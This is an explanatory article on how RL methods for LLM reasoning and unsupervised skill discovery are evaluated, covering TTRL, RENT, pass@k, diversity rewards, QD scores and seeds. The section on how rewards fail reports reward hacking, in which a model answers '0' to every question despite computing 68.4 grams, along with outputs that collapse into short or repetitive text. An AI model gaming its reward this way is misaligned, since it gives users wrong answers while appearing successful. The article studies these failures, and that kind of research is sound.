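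Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL), a method from 2025, bases its reward on agreement among a model's answers. The model answers a question several times, and each response with the most common answer earns 1 while the rest earn 0. If five of eight responses give 12, two give 15 and one gives 9, the five responses that give 12 earn the reward whether or not 12 is correct.

RENT, the method that Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) present in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, uses confidence. Its reward is the negative entropy of the model's choices, averaged over the response:

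r(y) = −(1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ)

Here y is the response, T is its number of tokens and pₜ is the distribution from which the model draws token t. The reward reaches its maximum of 0 when the model gives every token it draws a probability of 1. Other methods multiply the probabilities of the response's tokens, or measure how far each distribution is from one in which all tokens are equally likely. A method named Intuitor uses the second measure, which is called self-certainty.

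As Prabhudesai and colleagues point out, this reverses the aim of exploration methods such as APT, which seek high entropy.

### One training run, four scores

The most common score is *pass@1*, the chance that a single sampled response is correct, averaged over the questions. Researchers usually estimate it from 16 or 32 samples per question. *Pass@k* is the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the right answer to a question has probability p, k samples include it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. *Majority accuracy* is the share of questions on which the most common of many sampled answers is correct. *Self-agreement* is the average share of samples that give the most common answer, and it can be computed without knowing the correct answers.

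In a constructed example, a model gives the right answer with probability 0.5 on 60% of the questions, where that answer is its most common one. On the other 40%, it gives the right answer with probability 0.3 and a single wrong answer with probability 0.5. Training then moves all the probability on each question to the answer that was most common.

| Score | Before | After | What the score suggests |
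|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.42 | 0.60 | The model improved |
| Majority accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 | It learned nothing new |
| Pass@8 | 0.97 | 0.60 | It lost many correct answers |
| Self-agreement | 0.50 | 1.00 | Training succeeded completely |

Before training, pass@1 is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3, and pass@8 is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5⁸) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7⁸). After training, every sample gives the same answer, so drawing more samples no longer helps.

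Which score matters depends on how people will use the model. Someone who asks each question once gets more correct answers than before training. Someone who already samples many answers and takes the most common one gets the same accuracy from fewer samples. A user with a reliable checker, such as a program that tests computer code, could find a correct answer among eight on 97% of the questions before training, but on only 60% afterwards. Self-agreement is the average majority-vote reward, so it measures exactly what the training optimizes and can reach 1 even if every answer is wrong.

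### Early gains and what they were compared with

Prabhudesai and colleagues trained six models from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families on four sets of maths questions and one of science questions. RENT raised the scores, but a model can also gain points by learning to put its answer where the scoring program reads it. To check for this, they also trained the same models with a reward for correct formatting alone. RENT did better in 25 of the 30 comparisons.

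For one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they also tried TTRL, Intuitor and a random reward of 0 or 1. The table shows average accuracy in percent, calculated here from their results on each set. AIME, a school competition, supplied only 30 questions, so a ten-point difference there equals three questions.

| Reward | All five sets | Without AIME |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 50.2 | 60.1 |
| Correct format only | 52.8 | 62.1 |
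| Random | 52.8 | 62.1 |
| Intuitor | 55.5 | 64.4 |
| TTRL | 55.9 | 65.6 |
| RENT | 57.7 | 65.4 |

Random rewards produced a gain about a third as large as RENT's and scored nearly the same as the format reward on each of the five benchmarks. The rest of RENT's gain is better evidence that confidence is a useful signal. But RENT's lead over TTRL comes entirely from AIME.

These models also trained on the test questions, without the answers, in every set except GSM8K. This is legitimate if the aim is to adapt a model to a particular batch of questions, but it does not show how the model would do on new ones. On GSM8K, which has separate training questions, RENT clearly beat the format reward only with the Mistral model, by 49.2% to 39.3%. It scored slightly lower than the format reward with three of the other five models. All five had little room to improve, because they already scored between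 75% and 96% with the format reward.

TTRL has raised models' accuracy above that of the original model's majority vote, which would not be expected from the constructed example. He et al., some of whom had developed TTRL, applied it to two maths models on the 30 AIME questions from 2024. The smaller model's pass@1 after training was 48.9%, compared with 37.3% for the original model's majority vote over 1,024 samples. For the larger model, the figures were 68.1% and 50.8%.

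If training had only strengthened each question's most common answer, pass@1 could not have exceeded majority accuracy. The most common answer must have changed on several questions, perhaps because training on one question affected others. He and colleagues conclude that TTRL lets the model solve a broader range of problems. Their comparison does not establish this, because the original model may have given the right answer to those questions in, say, 20% of samples while giving a wrong one more often. Showing a broader range would require comparing pass@k at a large k.

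### How the rewards fail

He and colleagues also explain why these rewards usually strengthen what a model already prefers. Suppose the most common answer to a question has probability p, and a penalty of strength β discourages the model from moving far from its current policy. If training on the majority-vote reward ran to its optimum, the new probability would be

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

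With β = 1, a probability of 0.5 would rise to 0.73, and further rounds would take it to 0.88 and 0.95. Each real update makes only part of this change. But as long as the most common answer stays the same and each update raises its probability, that probability approaches 1, whether the answer is right or wrong. He et al. call this *sharpening* and extend the argument to confidence rewards.

In one test, a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, was trained on 25 maths questions, one at a time, with a confidence reward. Its preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three of them. On the other 22, the model became more certain of the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong.

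On about 17,000 questions, training with majority voting at first matched training with correct answers, but accuracy on the test questions later fell while the reward kept rising. He et al. varied four training settings for each of five rewards, and nearly all the runs eventually got worse. With the most stable settings for majority voting, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Taking more votes did not help. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples per question and within 220 with 16, but lasted through a full pass over the data with 8 or fewer.

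The rewards failed in different ways. Majority voting and self-certainty deteriorated slowly. Multiplying token probabilities led to very short responses, because each extra token lowers the product. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response gets a reward of 0.35 and a 100-token response gets less than 0.0001. Rewards that average over tokens led to repetition instead. For example, a 20-token response with an average entropy of 0.5 bits per token can lower that average to 0.1 bits by adding 80 perfectly predictable tokens. Response length and repetition are easy to measure and would reveal both problems while the reward is still rising.

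The model remained stable for 600 steps when trained on 32 or 128 questions, but collapsed when trained on 512 or more. In one experiment, He and colleagues chose 32 questions on which the model's most common answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, the majority answer was wrong on every training question, yet scores on two separate maths competitions had risen. An evaluator who looked only at the training questions would have concluded that the model had learned only mistakes. The sharpening argument alone does not explain the improvement, because it treats each question in isolation.

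The most obvious way majority voting can fail is that the model learns to give the same answer to every question. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could exploit majority voting by answering "0" to every maths problem. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) observed this behaviour in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* After 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on a question about the top speed of a wheel. Because all its samples agreed on 0, each response earned the full reward.

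Zhang and colleagues proposed rewarding responses whose intermediate steps point towards their own final answer. This might discourage a model from working towards 68.4 and then writing 0. However, the method compares each response's answer with different answers from other samples, so it has nothing to compare it with once every sample ends in 0.

Rahman and colleagues found that only maths-specialised Qwen models improved with majority voting, and that self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried. An earlier study by He and colleagues found self-certainty to be among the more stable rewards. The two groups used different models and training data, so neither result about self-certainty should be assumed to hold in general.

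### Why results on Qwen models need extra controls

Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that even random or incorrect rewards sometimes work as well as correct ones. Rahman and colleagues cite the same paper for the finding that methods which succeed on one model family often fail on another. Researchers have usually tested Alibaba's Qwen models. Prabhudesai and colleagues suggest that the updates from wrong answers may cancel out while those from right answers add up, but they did not test this explanation.

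Another concern from 2025 is *data contamination*, the possibility that a model's original training data included the test questions and their answers. He and colleagues cite it as a reason for comparing model families. If a model has memorised an answer, that answer may already be its most common one. Any reward that makes the model give its most common answers more often would then raise the score, and the improvement would look like better reasoning.

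Rahman and colleagues provide indirect evidence on this by replacing some correct labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on maths and science when 70% of the labels were wrong. Once half the labels were wrong, a Qwen model did worse on puzzles about graphs, which are rare in training data, and Llama models did worse on maths and science. The wrong labels evidently mattered less where the model already had more exposure to the subject.

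Contamination would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary training on mathematical text. The maths versions of Qwen2.5 were trained on an extra trillion tokens of it. Rahman and colleagues trained a Llama model on 52 billion tokens of such text, then on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. The model then improved when rewarded by majority vote and when rewarded using mostly wrong labels, so prior training can make a model respond well to poor rewards. Qwen may also have seen the benchmark questions, and ruling that out requires testing it on questions written after its training data was collected.

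The models trained in these experiments all had at most about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems are thought to have. It is unclear whether larger models would do better. In the two families where He and colleagues compared sizes, the larger model collapsed sooner.

### Different wording or a different approach

Training may also reduce the number of ways a model solves questions it still gets right. Some methods counter this by rewarding diverse solutions. They also reward correct answers, so they are not unsupervised, but they show the overlap between objective and metric more clearly than any of the methods above.

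In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested two of them, DQO and DIVER. DQO converts solutions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and rewards sets of solutions whose lists differ. DIVER adds a bonus to each correct solution, either for wording unlike that of the other solutions or for equations that the others do not contain. To find out whether the models were also using different approaches, such as algebra instead of geometry, Lee and colleagues calculated the expected number of different approaches among 16 correct solutions. An approach that accounts for 4 of 64 recorded solutions adds 0.69 to this number, because a random 16 of the 64 would include it 69% of the time.

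The table gives their results for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, averaged over three training runs. The pass scores, in percent, come from a separate set of competition questions.

| Training reward | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 15.2 | 60.3 | 2.30 |
| Correctness only | 28.4 | 65.1 | 1.71 |
| Correctness and DQO | 25.8 | 63.0 | 1.69 |
| Correctness and DIVER, wording | 28.8 | 66.5 | 1.61 |
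| Correctness and DIVER, equations | 29.3 | 65.2 | 1.75 |

Every trained model used fewer approaches than the original, so the diversity rewards did not prevent the decline. There is no good evidence that they made it worse, because the differences among the trained models are within the variation between runs.

Between steps 25 and 100, DIVER's scores rose on both of the measures it was trained on. Lee and colleagues traced 80.6% of the rise in textual diversity to pairs of solutions that used the same approach but increasingly different wording. Textual diversity can rise even when fewer pairs use different approaches. Suppose, for example, that 80% of pairs share an approach and have an average textual distance of 0.5, while the other pairs have a distance of 0.7. The overall diversity is 0.54. If same-approach pairs then grow to 90% of the total and their average distance to 0.6, the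 overall diversity rises to 0.61, although the share of pairs using different approaches has halved from 20% to 10%.

This conclusion depends on how the solutions are sorted into different approaches. Lee and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.2, to sort them and checked it against human labels for 80 pairs. Two annotators judged each pair and agreed on 64, and the researchers settled the other 16. GPT-5.2 matched 85% of the final labels, including 62 of the 64 on which the annotators agreed, which implies that it matched only 6 of the 16 disputed ones. It was also instructed to merge approaches when in doubt, so the counts are probably too low for all the models.

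With Claude Sonnet 5 as a second judge, all the trained models still used fewer approaches than the original, but their order changed. In the single run that both judges assessed, the equation version of DIVER had the most approaches of any trained model according to GPT-5.2 and the fewest according to Claude. The decline in approaches is therefore much better established than any ranking of the methods.

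Lee and colleagues then rewarded the number of approaches directly, using a third model, from the Qwen family, as the judge during training. By that judge's count, two of three versions of this reward ended with slightly more approaches than training on correctness alone (1.79 and 1.71, against 1.70). By GPT-5.2's count, all three ended with substantially fewer (1.43 to 1.50, against 1.79). If the researchers had also used the Qwen judge for evaluation, they could have reported a small increase.

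Counting the different approaches in a set of solutions is harder than measuring differences in wording, but it is useful. Lee and colleagues took a majority vote over 16 solutions from GPT-4o-mini. Accuracy was 65.2% when all the solutions followed one approach and 71.6% when they were split equally among four.

Measured diversity depends on the formula as well as the judge. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama models gave more diverse responses than Qwen models but improved less on new questions. Their diversity score is the effective number of approaches minus 1, divided by the actual number minus 1. Sixteen responses split evenly between two approaches therefore score 1, as do sixteen split evenly among eight. Llama may have divided its responses more evenly without using more approaches. Rahman and colleagues also had a language model judge whether the reasoning in each response supported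 the final answer. On maths, many of Llama's correct answers failed this test, and its lead in diversity disappeared when they counted only responses that passed.

### Does a lower pass@k mean lost ability?

In 2025, Yue and colleagues questioned whether reinforcement learning gives a language model any new reasoning capacity. Rahman and colleagues cite their work for the observation that pass@1 and pass@k can diverge during training, and Lee and colleagues cite it for the claim that trained models cover a narrower range of tasks. On this view, a rise in pass@1 with a fall in pass@k means the model has become more reliable on some questions while becoming less reliable on others.

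Rahman and colleagues found that pass@1 and pass@k mostly rose together. Training a maths-specialised Qwen model on eight correctly labelled questions raised its MATH-500 score by 29.7 points at pass@1, 12.3 at pass@4, 6.2 at pass@8 and 2.6 at pass@16. Pass@k therefore need not fall, but the gain shrinks quickly as k grows, and the experiment stopped at 16 samples, so it does not rule out a loss at much larger k. Lee and colleagues also found that pass@32 mostly rose, even as the number of approaches fell. Pass@k is therefore a poor measure of diversity, since a model can solve more questions while using fewer approaches to each. Both experiments rewarded correct answers. Majority voting could be worse for pass@k because it also reinforces wrong answers.

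When pass@k does fall, the model may still be able to produce the missing answers. Suppose training cuts the probability of a right answer from 0.3 to 0.001. Pass@8 on that question drops from 94% to 0.8%, but 5,000 samples would still include a right answer more than 99% of the time. A user who draws only eight samples would almost never see it, but a researcher studying what the model can produce would still count it, and a little further training might make it likely again.

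A high pass@k can mislead too, because it gives credit for guesses. On multiple-choice questions with four options, random guessing achieves a pass@16 of 99%. He et al. also tested whether the gap between pass@256 and pass@1 predicts how much a model will gain from training with correct answers. Across seven models, the number of steps a model could train on majority votes before collapsing predicted this gain better. They say this measure needs no labels, but they define collapse by comparing the rewards with the correct answers, so someone without labels would need another way to detect it.

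A low pass@k alone is not enough to determine what a model has lost. For example, if the Qwen model that answered 0 always gives that answer, its pass@k on the sucrose question is zero for any k, even though its written reasoning contains the correct 68.4 grams.

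## Designing a comparison that does not favour one method

Coverage, discriminability, performance on later tasks, human ratings and pass@k can each favour one kind of agent, so relying on a single metric will not make a comparison fair. Researchers can make it fairer by deciding what to measure before they see results, testing every method on the metrics used for the others, and publishing the scores that count against their own method.

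### From the claim to the published results

Experiments should start from a question, according to Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that the aim should be to understand an algorithm's properties, not to show that the algorithm is good. For unsupervised agents, a researcher can proceed in this order:

1. State the claim in a form that could turn out false. "Our method learns better skills" is too vague. "A controller reaches more of these goals with our skills than with DIAYN's" is testable.
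2. Choose the metrics and write them down before tuning any method.
3. Include at least one metric that none of the compared methods optimises.
4. Score every method on every method's training objective.
5. Give all methods the same features, tuning budget and data.
6. Report all results, including the environments where the new method lost.

The metrics come before tuning because tuning shows researchers what their agent is good at, and they may then pick metrics that suit it.

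A method that is tuned more than its rival can come out ahead by luck alone. Suppose a new method has 20 settings, all with a true score of 0.50, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.10. The best of the 20 measurements will be about 0.69 on average, while an equally good baseline tested at one published setting will average 0.50. Patterson and colleagues recommend a two-stage procedure that removes this bias. Researchers first choose a setting using several runs of each candidate, then run the chosen setting again and report only the new runs. The baseline still needs the same number of tuning trials, because in practice some settings really are better than others.

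It is fairer to tune the size of the skill code separately for each method, with the same number of trials for each, than to fix one size for all. CIC, for instance, needs a large code, so a single size would favour the methods that work well at that size.

Giving features to only one method can also give it an advantage. In *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic*, Grillotti, Faldor and colleagues (2024) train an agent that receives features such as foot contacts as part of its task. It learns to match the average feature values specified by the skill code, for example keeping one foot on the ground 10% of the time and the other 60%. Methods such as AURORA and SMERL learn which differences between behaviours to count. If the first agent shows a greater variety of foot contacts, part of its lead may come from having been given foot contacts as a feature. Researchers can give the features to every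 method or, where a method cannot use them, report this next to the result.

Researchers also need to define "the same data". Patterson and colleagues describe an agent that spends 9,999 steps exploring in its first episode, while another finds the goal in 100 steps. If researchers count episodes, the first agent seems to learn faster, although it has had far more experience. Counting steps corrects this. A third option, equal computing time, favours methods that run quickly but need a lot of data.

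### Three methods scored on three objectives

The fourth step produces a cross-scoring table. In this constructed example, all scores run from 0 to 1.

| Method | State entropy | Discriminability | Displacement | Average without own metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Discriminability | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.325 |
| Distance | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

Each method wins on its own metric. Without their own metrics, the distance method leads clearly and the other two are close.

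These averages are flawed because each covers a different pair of metrics. A stricter comparison of two methods uses only metrics that neither of them optimises. The distance method wins both of its comparisons under this rule, which makes the result more convincing. It beats the novelty method on discriminability, 0.70 to 0.30, and the discriminability method on state entropy, 0.50 to 0.35.

The ranking still depends on which metrics are in the table. Suppose the researchers add one more. If they add the number of floor cells visited, the methods score 0.35, 0.25 and 0.90 in the order above, so the third does best on the new metric. If they instead add the share of requested poses the robot can hold, the scores are 0.20, 0.90 and 0.10, and the second does best.

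| Metrics included | Novelty | Discriminability | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original three | 0.35 | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| With floor cells | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| With poses held | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

Scoring the methods on floor cells increases the distance method's lead because this measure largely repeats displacement. A rule that excludes only a method's exact objective would not remove this overlap. The discriminability method ranks first on poses, although none of the methods trained on holding a pose.

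The scale of the scores also affects the comparison. If the researchers halve all displacement scores, perhaps because they assume a longer maximum distance, the novelty and discriminability methods tie at 0.25. Publishing the whole table is therefore better than publishing a single average.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025) compared their method, AutoQD, with five others. AutoQD derives its description of behaviour from the states and actions of each policy, whereas RegularQD, one of the five, uses descriptions designed by hand. One of their metrics uses RegularQD's descriptions, and another, the Vendi Score, measures similarity much as AutoQD does. AutoQD beat RegularQD on the first metric with all six robots. This is more persuasive than a win on the Vendi Score, although when a method loses on its own objective, a reader should also check whether the researchers running the comparison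 tuned it properly.

On two robots, the winner depended on the metric. On the half-cheetah, AutoQD came first by the hand-designed metric, second by the Vendi Score, and fifth of six when the Vendi Score was multiplied by average task performance. Many of its policies slid forward in new but slow ways. On the walker, AutoQD won by the hand-designed metric, but RegularQD had the higher Vendi Score, 10.2 to 8.4, so each method won on the metric closer to the other's objective. But the experiment had only three runs, and AutoQD's 8.4 had a standard error of 3.2.

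Hedayatian and Nikolaidis also varied the friction under another two-legged robot after training and tested each method's best policy. RegularQD had scored 20 times as high as DvD-ES on the hand-designed metric, but over the range of friction values DvD-ES scored 1,204 and RegularQD scored 30. AutoQD scored highest, at 1,430. For this robot, the hand-designed metric poorly predicted which of the two baselines would handle changed friction better.

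### Training an agent on the metric itself

A *direct-optimiser control* tests how informative a metric is. The researcher trains an additional agent only to maximise the metric, then runs it through all the same tests as the new method.

Suppose a new method visits 80 floor cells, its closest rival visits 50, and the developers claim on this basis that the new method prepares robots better for later tasks. Suppose also that a control agent, which earns a reward of 1 for each new floor cell it enters, visits 80 cells but completes only 10% of the later tasks, while the new method completes 70%. Visiting 80 cells then does not show that an agent is prepared for those tasks. The new method may still be good, but the developers should base their claim on its 70% completion rate.

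If the control matches the new method on every measure, that is some evidence that the metric is sound, and the more complicated method may be unnecessary. If the control scores poorly even on the metric it was trained to optimise, the test is inconclusive, because the metric may be hard to optimise or the control may be badly tuned. The control should therefore get the same tuning budget as the other agents.

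### Quality-diversity search as a test case

Quality-diversity search already includes a control of this kind. Algorithms such as MAP-Elites divide behaviours into a grid of cells, alter stored policies to produce new ones, and keep the policy with the highest *fitness* (here, total task reward) in each cell. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) lists the usual metrics as coverage (here, the share of cells filled) and the *QD score*, the sum of the stored policies' fitness values.

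Coverage and QD score measure what quality-diversity algorithms are trained to maximise. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (2021) describes these algorithms as maximising coverage, and *Efficient Quality-Diversity Optimization through Diverse Quality Species* (2023) defines their goal as the highest QD score. If fitness values are positive, every policy that MAP-Elites stores raises the QD score on its own grid.

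*Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) places every method's policies on the same predefined grid before scoring, so that a hundred near-copies of one good policy count only once. This makes the scores comparable, but a method that used that grid during training keeps its advantage. Using a metric without a grid does not necessarily remove this advantage either. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) and *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) both report a Vendi Score alongside coverage, but they calculate both metrics from the same behaviour features.

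Chalumeau and colleagues faced this problem when they compared quality-diversity and mutual-information methods. They trained each method for two hours on one graphics card in seven environments, with five runs each. They sorted policies into a grid by the robot's final position in four environments and by how long each foot touched the ground in the other three.

In one comparison of MAP-Elites and its variant PGA-MAP-Elites with mutual-information methods, the researchers acknowledged that the first two trained on the same features used to compute the quality-diversity (QD) score, which biased the score in their favour. To reduce this bias, they set the mutual-information methods to diversify position in the four environments where the score was based on position. They could not do the same for foot contacts, because the score used the average over an episode, which cannot be computed from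 a single state.

The comparison was also difficult because each mutual-information agent had only five skills, while the grid had 1,024 cells. Chalumeau and colleagues therefore saved each agent's skills every 100,000 training steps and added them to the grid. This was generous to the agents because the grid could include skills they later lost. Even if no two saved skills fell in the same cell, filling the grid would still take at least 205 saves, or 20.5 million steps.

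The QD score also depends on a constant that Chalumeau and colleagues added to every fitness value so that filling another cell would always raise the score. Suppose one method fills 100 cells with an average fitness of 500, and another fills 400 cells with an average of 100. Without the constant, the first method leads by 50,000 to 40,000. With 1,000 added to each fitness value, the second leads by 440,000 to 150,000. A larger constant brings the QD score closer to plain coverage.

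The results on the half-cheetah show how far the QD score can differ from the other tests. The first two columns of numbers are medians over five runs. In the hurdle test, a new controller chose among the learned skills every ten steps.

| Method | Family | QD score, millions | Best fitness | Cleared hurdles consistently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | Quality diversity | 3.05 | 1,230 | No |
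| PGA-MAP-Elites | Quality diversity | 2.98 | 1,750 | Yes |
| AURORA | Quality diversity | 2.45 | 1,210 | No |
| PGA-AURORA | Quality diversity | 2.39 | 1,470 | No |
| DIAYN with task reward | Mutual information | 1.68 | 2,130 | Yes |
| DADS with task reward | Mutual information | 0.83 | 1,890 | No |
| SMERL, DIAYN version | Mutual information | 0.79 | 1,890 | No |
| SMERL, DADS version | Mutual information | 0.75 | 1,920 | No |

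MAP-Elites, the direct optimiser here, has the highest QD score but fails the hurdle test, while DIAYN with a task reward passes with a little over half that score. A high QD score therefore does not show that a controller can use the skills. PGA-MAP-Elites, which also improves its policies with reinforcement learning, passes with nearly the same QD score as MAP-Elites.

Shared features do not explain the whole result. AURORA learns its own description of behaviour, yet its median QD score was higher than every mutual-information method's in six of the seven environments. However, AURORA trains by building a large collection of policies, and the QD score favours large collections whichever features they use.

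The methods rank differently on best fitness. A mutual-information method had the highest value in four environments, PGA-MAP-Elites led in two, and several methods from both families tied in the last. The tuning results favour the evolutionary methods. In the environment that rewards an ant for saving energy, DADS with a task reward and MAP-Elites had almost equal QD scores at their chosen settings (305,000 and 304,000), but MAP-Elites had a clearly higher median over a range of reasonable settings. The same was true of the median in the three running environments.

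Chalumeau and colleagues also changed gravity or the strength of one leg after training, then picked the policy that performed best without retraining it. For changes below 50%, the two PGA methods did about as well as the mutual-information methods, while MAP-Elites and AURORA did worse. A quality-diversity method did best in 10 of the 12 most extreme cases. With gravity at a quarter of its normal value, PGA-MAP-Elites lost at most 40% of its performance, while the mutual-information methods lost at least 60%.

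This test does not reuse the QD score, but is not completely neutral. Choosing the best policy after trying them all favours methods with many policies, and a real robot might not survive hundreds of trials. Earlier work had also shown that varied foot contacts help robots recover from leg damage, so MAP-Elites and PGA-MAP-Elites trained on features already known to suit such a test. PGA-AURORA adapted well without those features, which suggests that they were not essential.

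The comparison is good evidence that evolutionary methods are competitive when simulation is fast, but not that they would win with equal data. Chalumeau and colleagues note that such methods can need a hundred times as many interactions with the environment, so limiting steps instead of hours might have reversed many of the results.

### Seeds, interquartile means and confidence intervals

Two runs of the same method can give very different scores because training involves random choices. A *seed* is the number that starts the random-number generator. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed "an anecdote", and researchers usually repeat an experiment with several seeds.

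In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. They then drew small samples from these runs to imitate typical papers, most of which used three to ten. The median score over the games varied so much between samples that the published order of two algorithms was probably wrong. A reliable median required about 50 to 100 runs.

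"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" (Agarwal et al., 2021) recommends the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all scores. For the scores 0.10, 0.20, 0.50, 0.52, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75 and 3.00, the interquartile mean is 0.58, while the ordinary mean is 0.80 because it includes the 3.00. The interquartile mean also varies less between samples than the median, which depends on only the one or two middle scores.

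A *confidence interval* shows how uncertain the result is. Agarwal and colleagues calculate it with a *stratified bootstrap*. For each task, they randomly draw as many scores as there were runs, with repeats allowed, and then compute the interquartile mean over all tasks. They repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the means. With only three runs, the interval tends to be too narrow. Interquartile means have since become common in unsupervised reinforcement learning, but some results still come from few runs, such as AutoQD's, which come from three.

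These tools reduce or reveal noise, which differs from run to run, but not bias, which is the same in every run. For example, a metric could add 0.10 to the score of the agent trained on it, even if another agent is equally useful, while scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.20.

| Runs per agent | Expected difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | −0.15 to 0.35 |
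| 100 | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.16 |

With five runs, the researcher would probably conclude that the difference is uncertain, but after 100 runs the interval excludes zero and the researcher becomes confident of an advantage that comes entirely from the metric.

Agarwal and colleagues found this kind of bias in how papers chose which score to report. Some papers reported the highest score reached during training instead of the score at the end. An algorithm called CURL had appeared to beat an older one, DER, partly because of such a procedure. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it did far better than the published CURL result. More runs of CURL under the old procedure would have made the comparison look more precise without removing the bias.

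The main results of Zhao and colleagues come from 1,920 fine-tuning runs, with eight seeds for each task and method. This greatly reduces the risk that the results are due to chance. But all the runs used the same 12 tasks and the same adaptation procedure, so we cannot tell from them whether the ranking would hold for a controller over frozen skills.

### Objections to using many metrics

Using more metrics gives researchers more chances to find one that favours their method. If five methods are equally good and ten independent metrics rank them at random, any given method has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of coming first on at least one metric. Researchers could then report only that metric.

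Fixing the list of metrics in advance and publishing every score makes it much harder to favour one method. Researchers can also name one main metric to judge the claim by and treat the others as supporting evidence. When a comparison involves many statistical tests, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends corrections such as Bonferroni's, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. Comparing a method with seven rivals in six environments takes 42 tests, so about two would appear significant by chance even if all the methods were equal. Bonferroni's correction lowers the threshold to 0.12%. Such corrections only work if researchers count every test, including the unfavourable ones.

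A long list of metrics can also contain less information than it seems to, so a short one whose metrics can disagree is more useful. Three of the four metrics that Yang and colleagues use to guide training ranked the agents on the ring the same way. Adding ten variants of displacement to the constructed table would only give displacement more weight.

A metric can be invalid even if no method optimises it, because it may measure something that nobody has reason to care about. For example, a researcher could count how often a robot's left knee passes 30 degrees. This metric is neutral in the sense that none of the methods trains on it, but it does not measure whether the robot is useful.

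Researchers have good reason to take the outside metric from the intended use. For a robot that may be damaged, performance with a weak leg is a sensible test even if it favours methods that learn many gaits, because many gaits are useful there. Such a test still contains a task prior, which the researcher should state. If nobody can name a use, the researcher should narrow the claim to something like "this method visits more floor cells", which requires no neutral metric.

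### A checklist for reading a published claim

The questions below apply to most papers in the field. The example used here is *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (Le Tolguenec, Teichteil-Konigsbuch and colleagues, 2024). Its method, LEADS, directs each skill towards states that earlier policies rarely visited and that other skills are unlikely to reach.

| Question | Answer for LEADS |
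|---|---|
| What is the claim? | Its skills explore better than seven earlier methods. |
| Does the metric repeat a training objective? | Largely. The score is coverage, and the objective favours rarely visited states. |
| Is there a test that no method optimised? | The main comparison has none, and coverage is its only score. |
| Did the methods get equal conditions? | All skill-based methods had six skills, and the curves compare equal numbers of samples. Six may suit some methods better than others. |
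| How many runs were there, and which ones are shown? | Five. The maps of skills show each method's best run for coverage. |
| Where did the new method not win? | It tied with SMM in the easiest maze and lost to CSD on a robot finger, 81.6% to 93.0%. |
| What is the narrowest claim the results support? | In four of six environments, LEADS covered more of the chosen features than any rival. |
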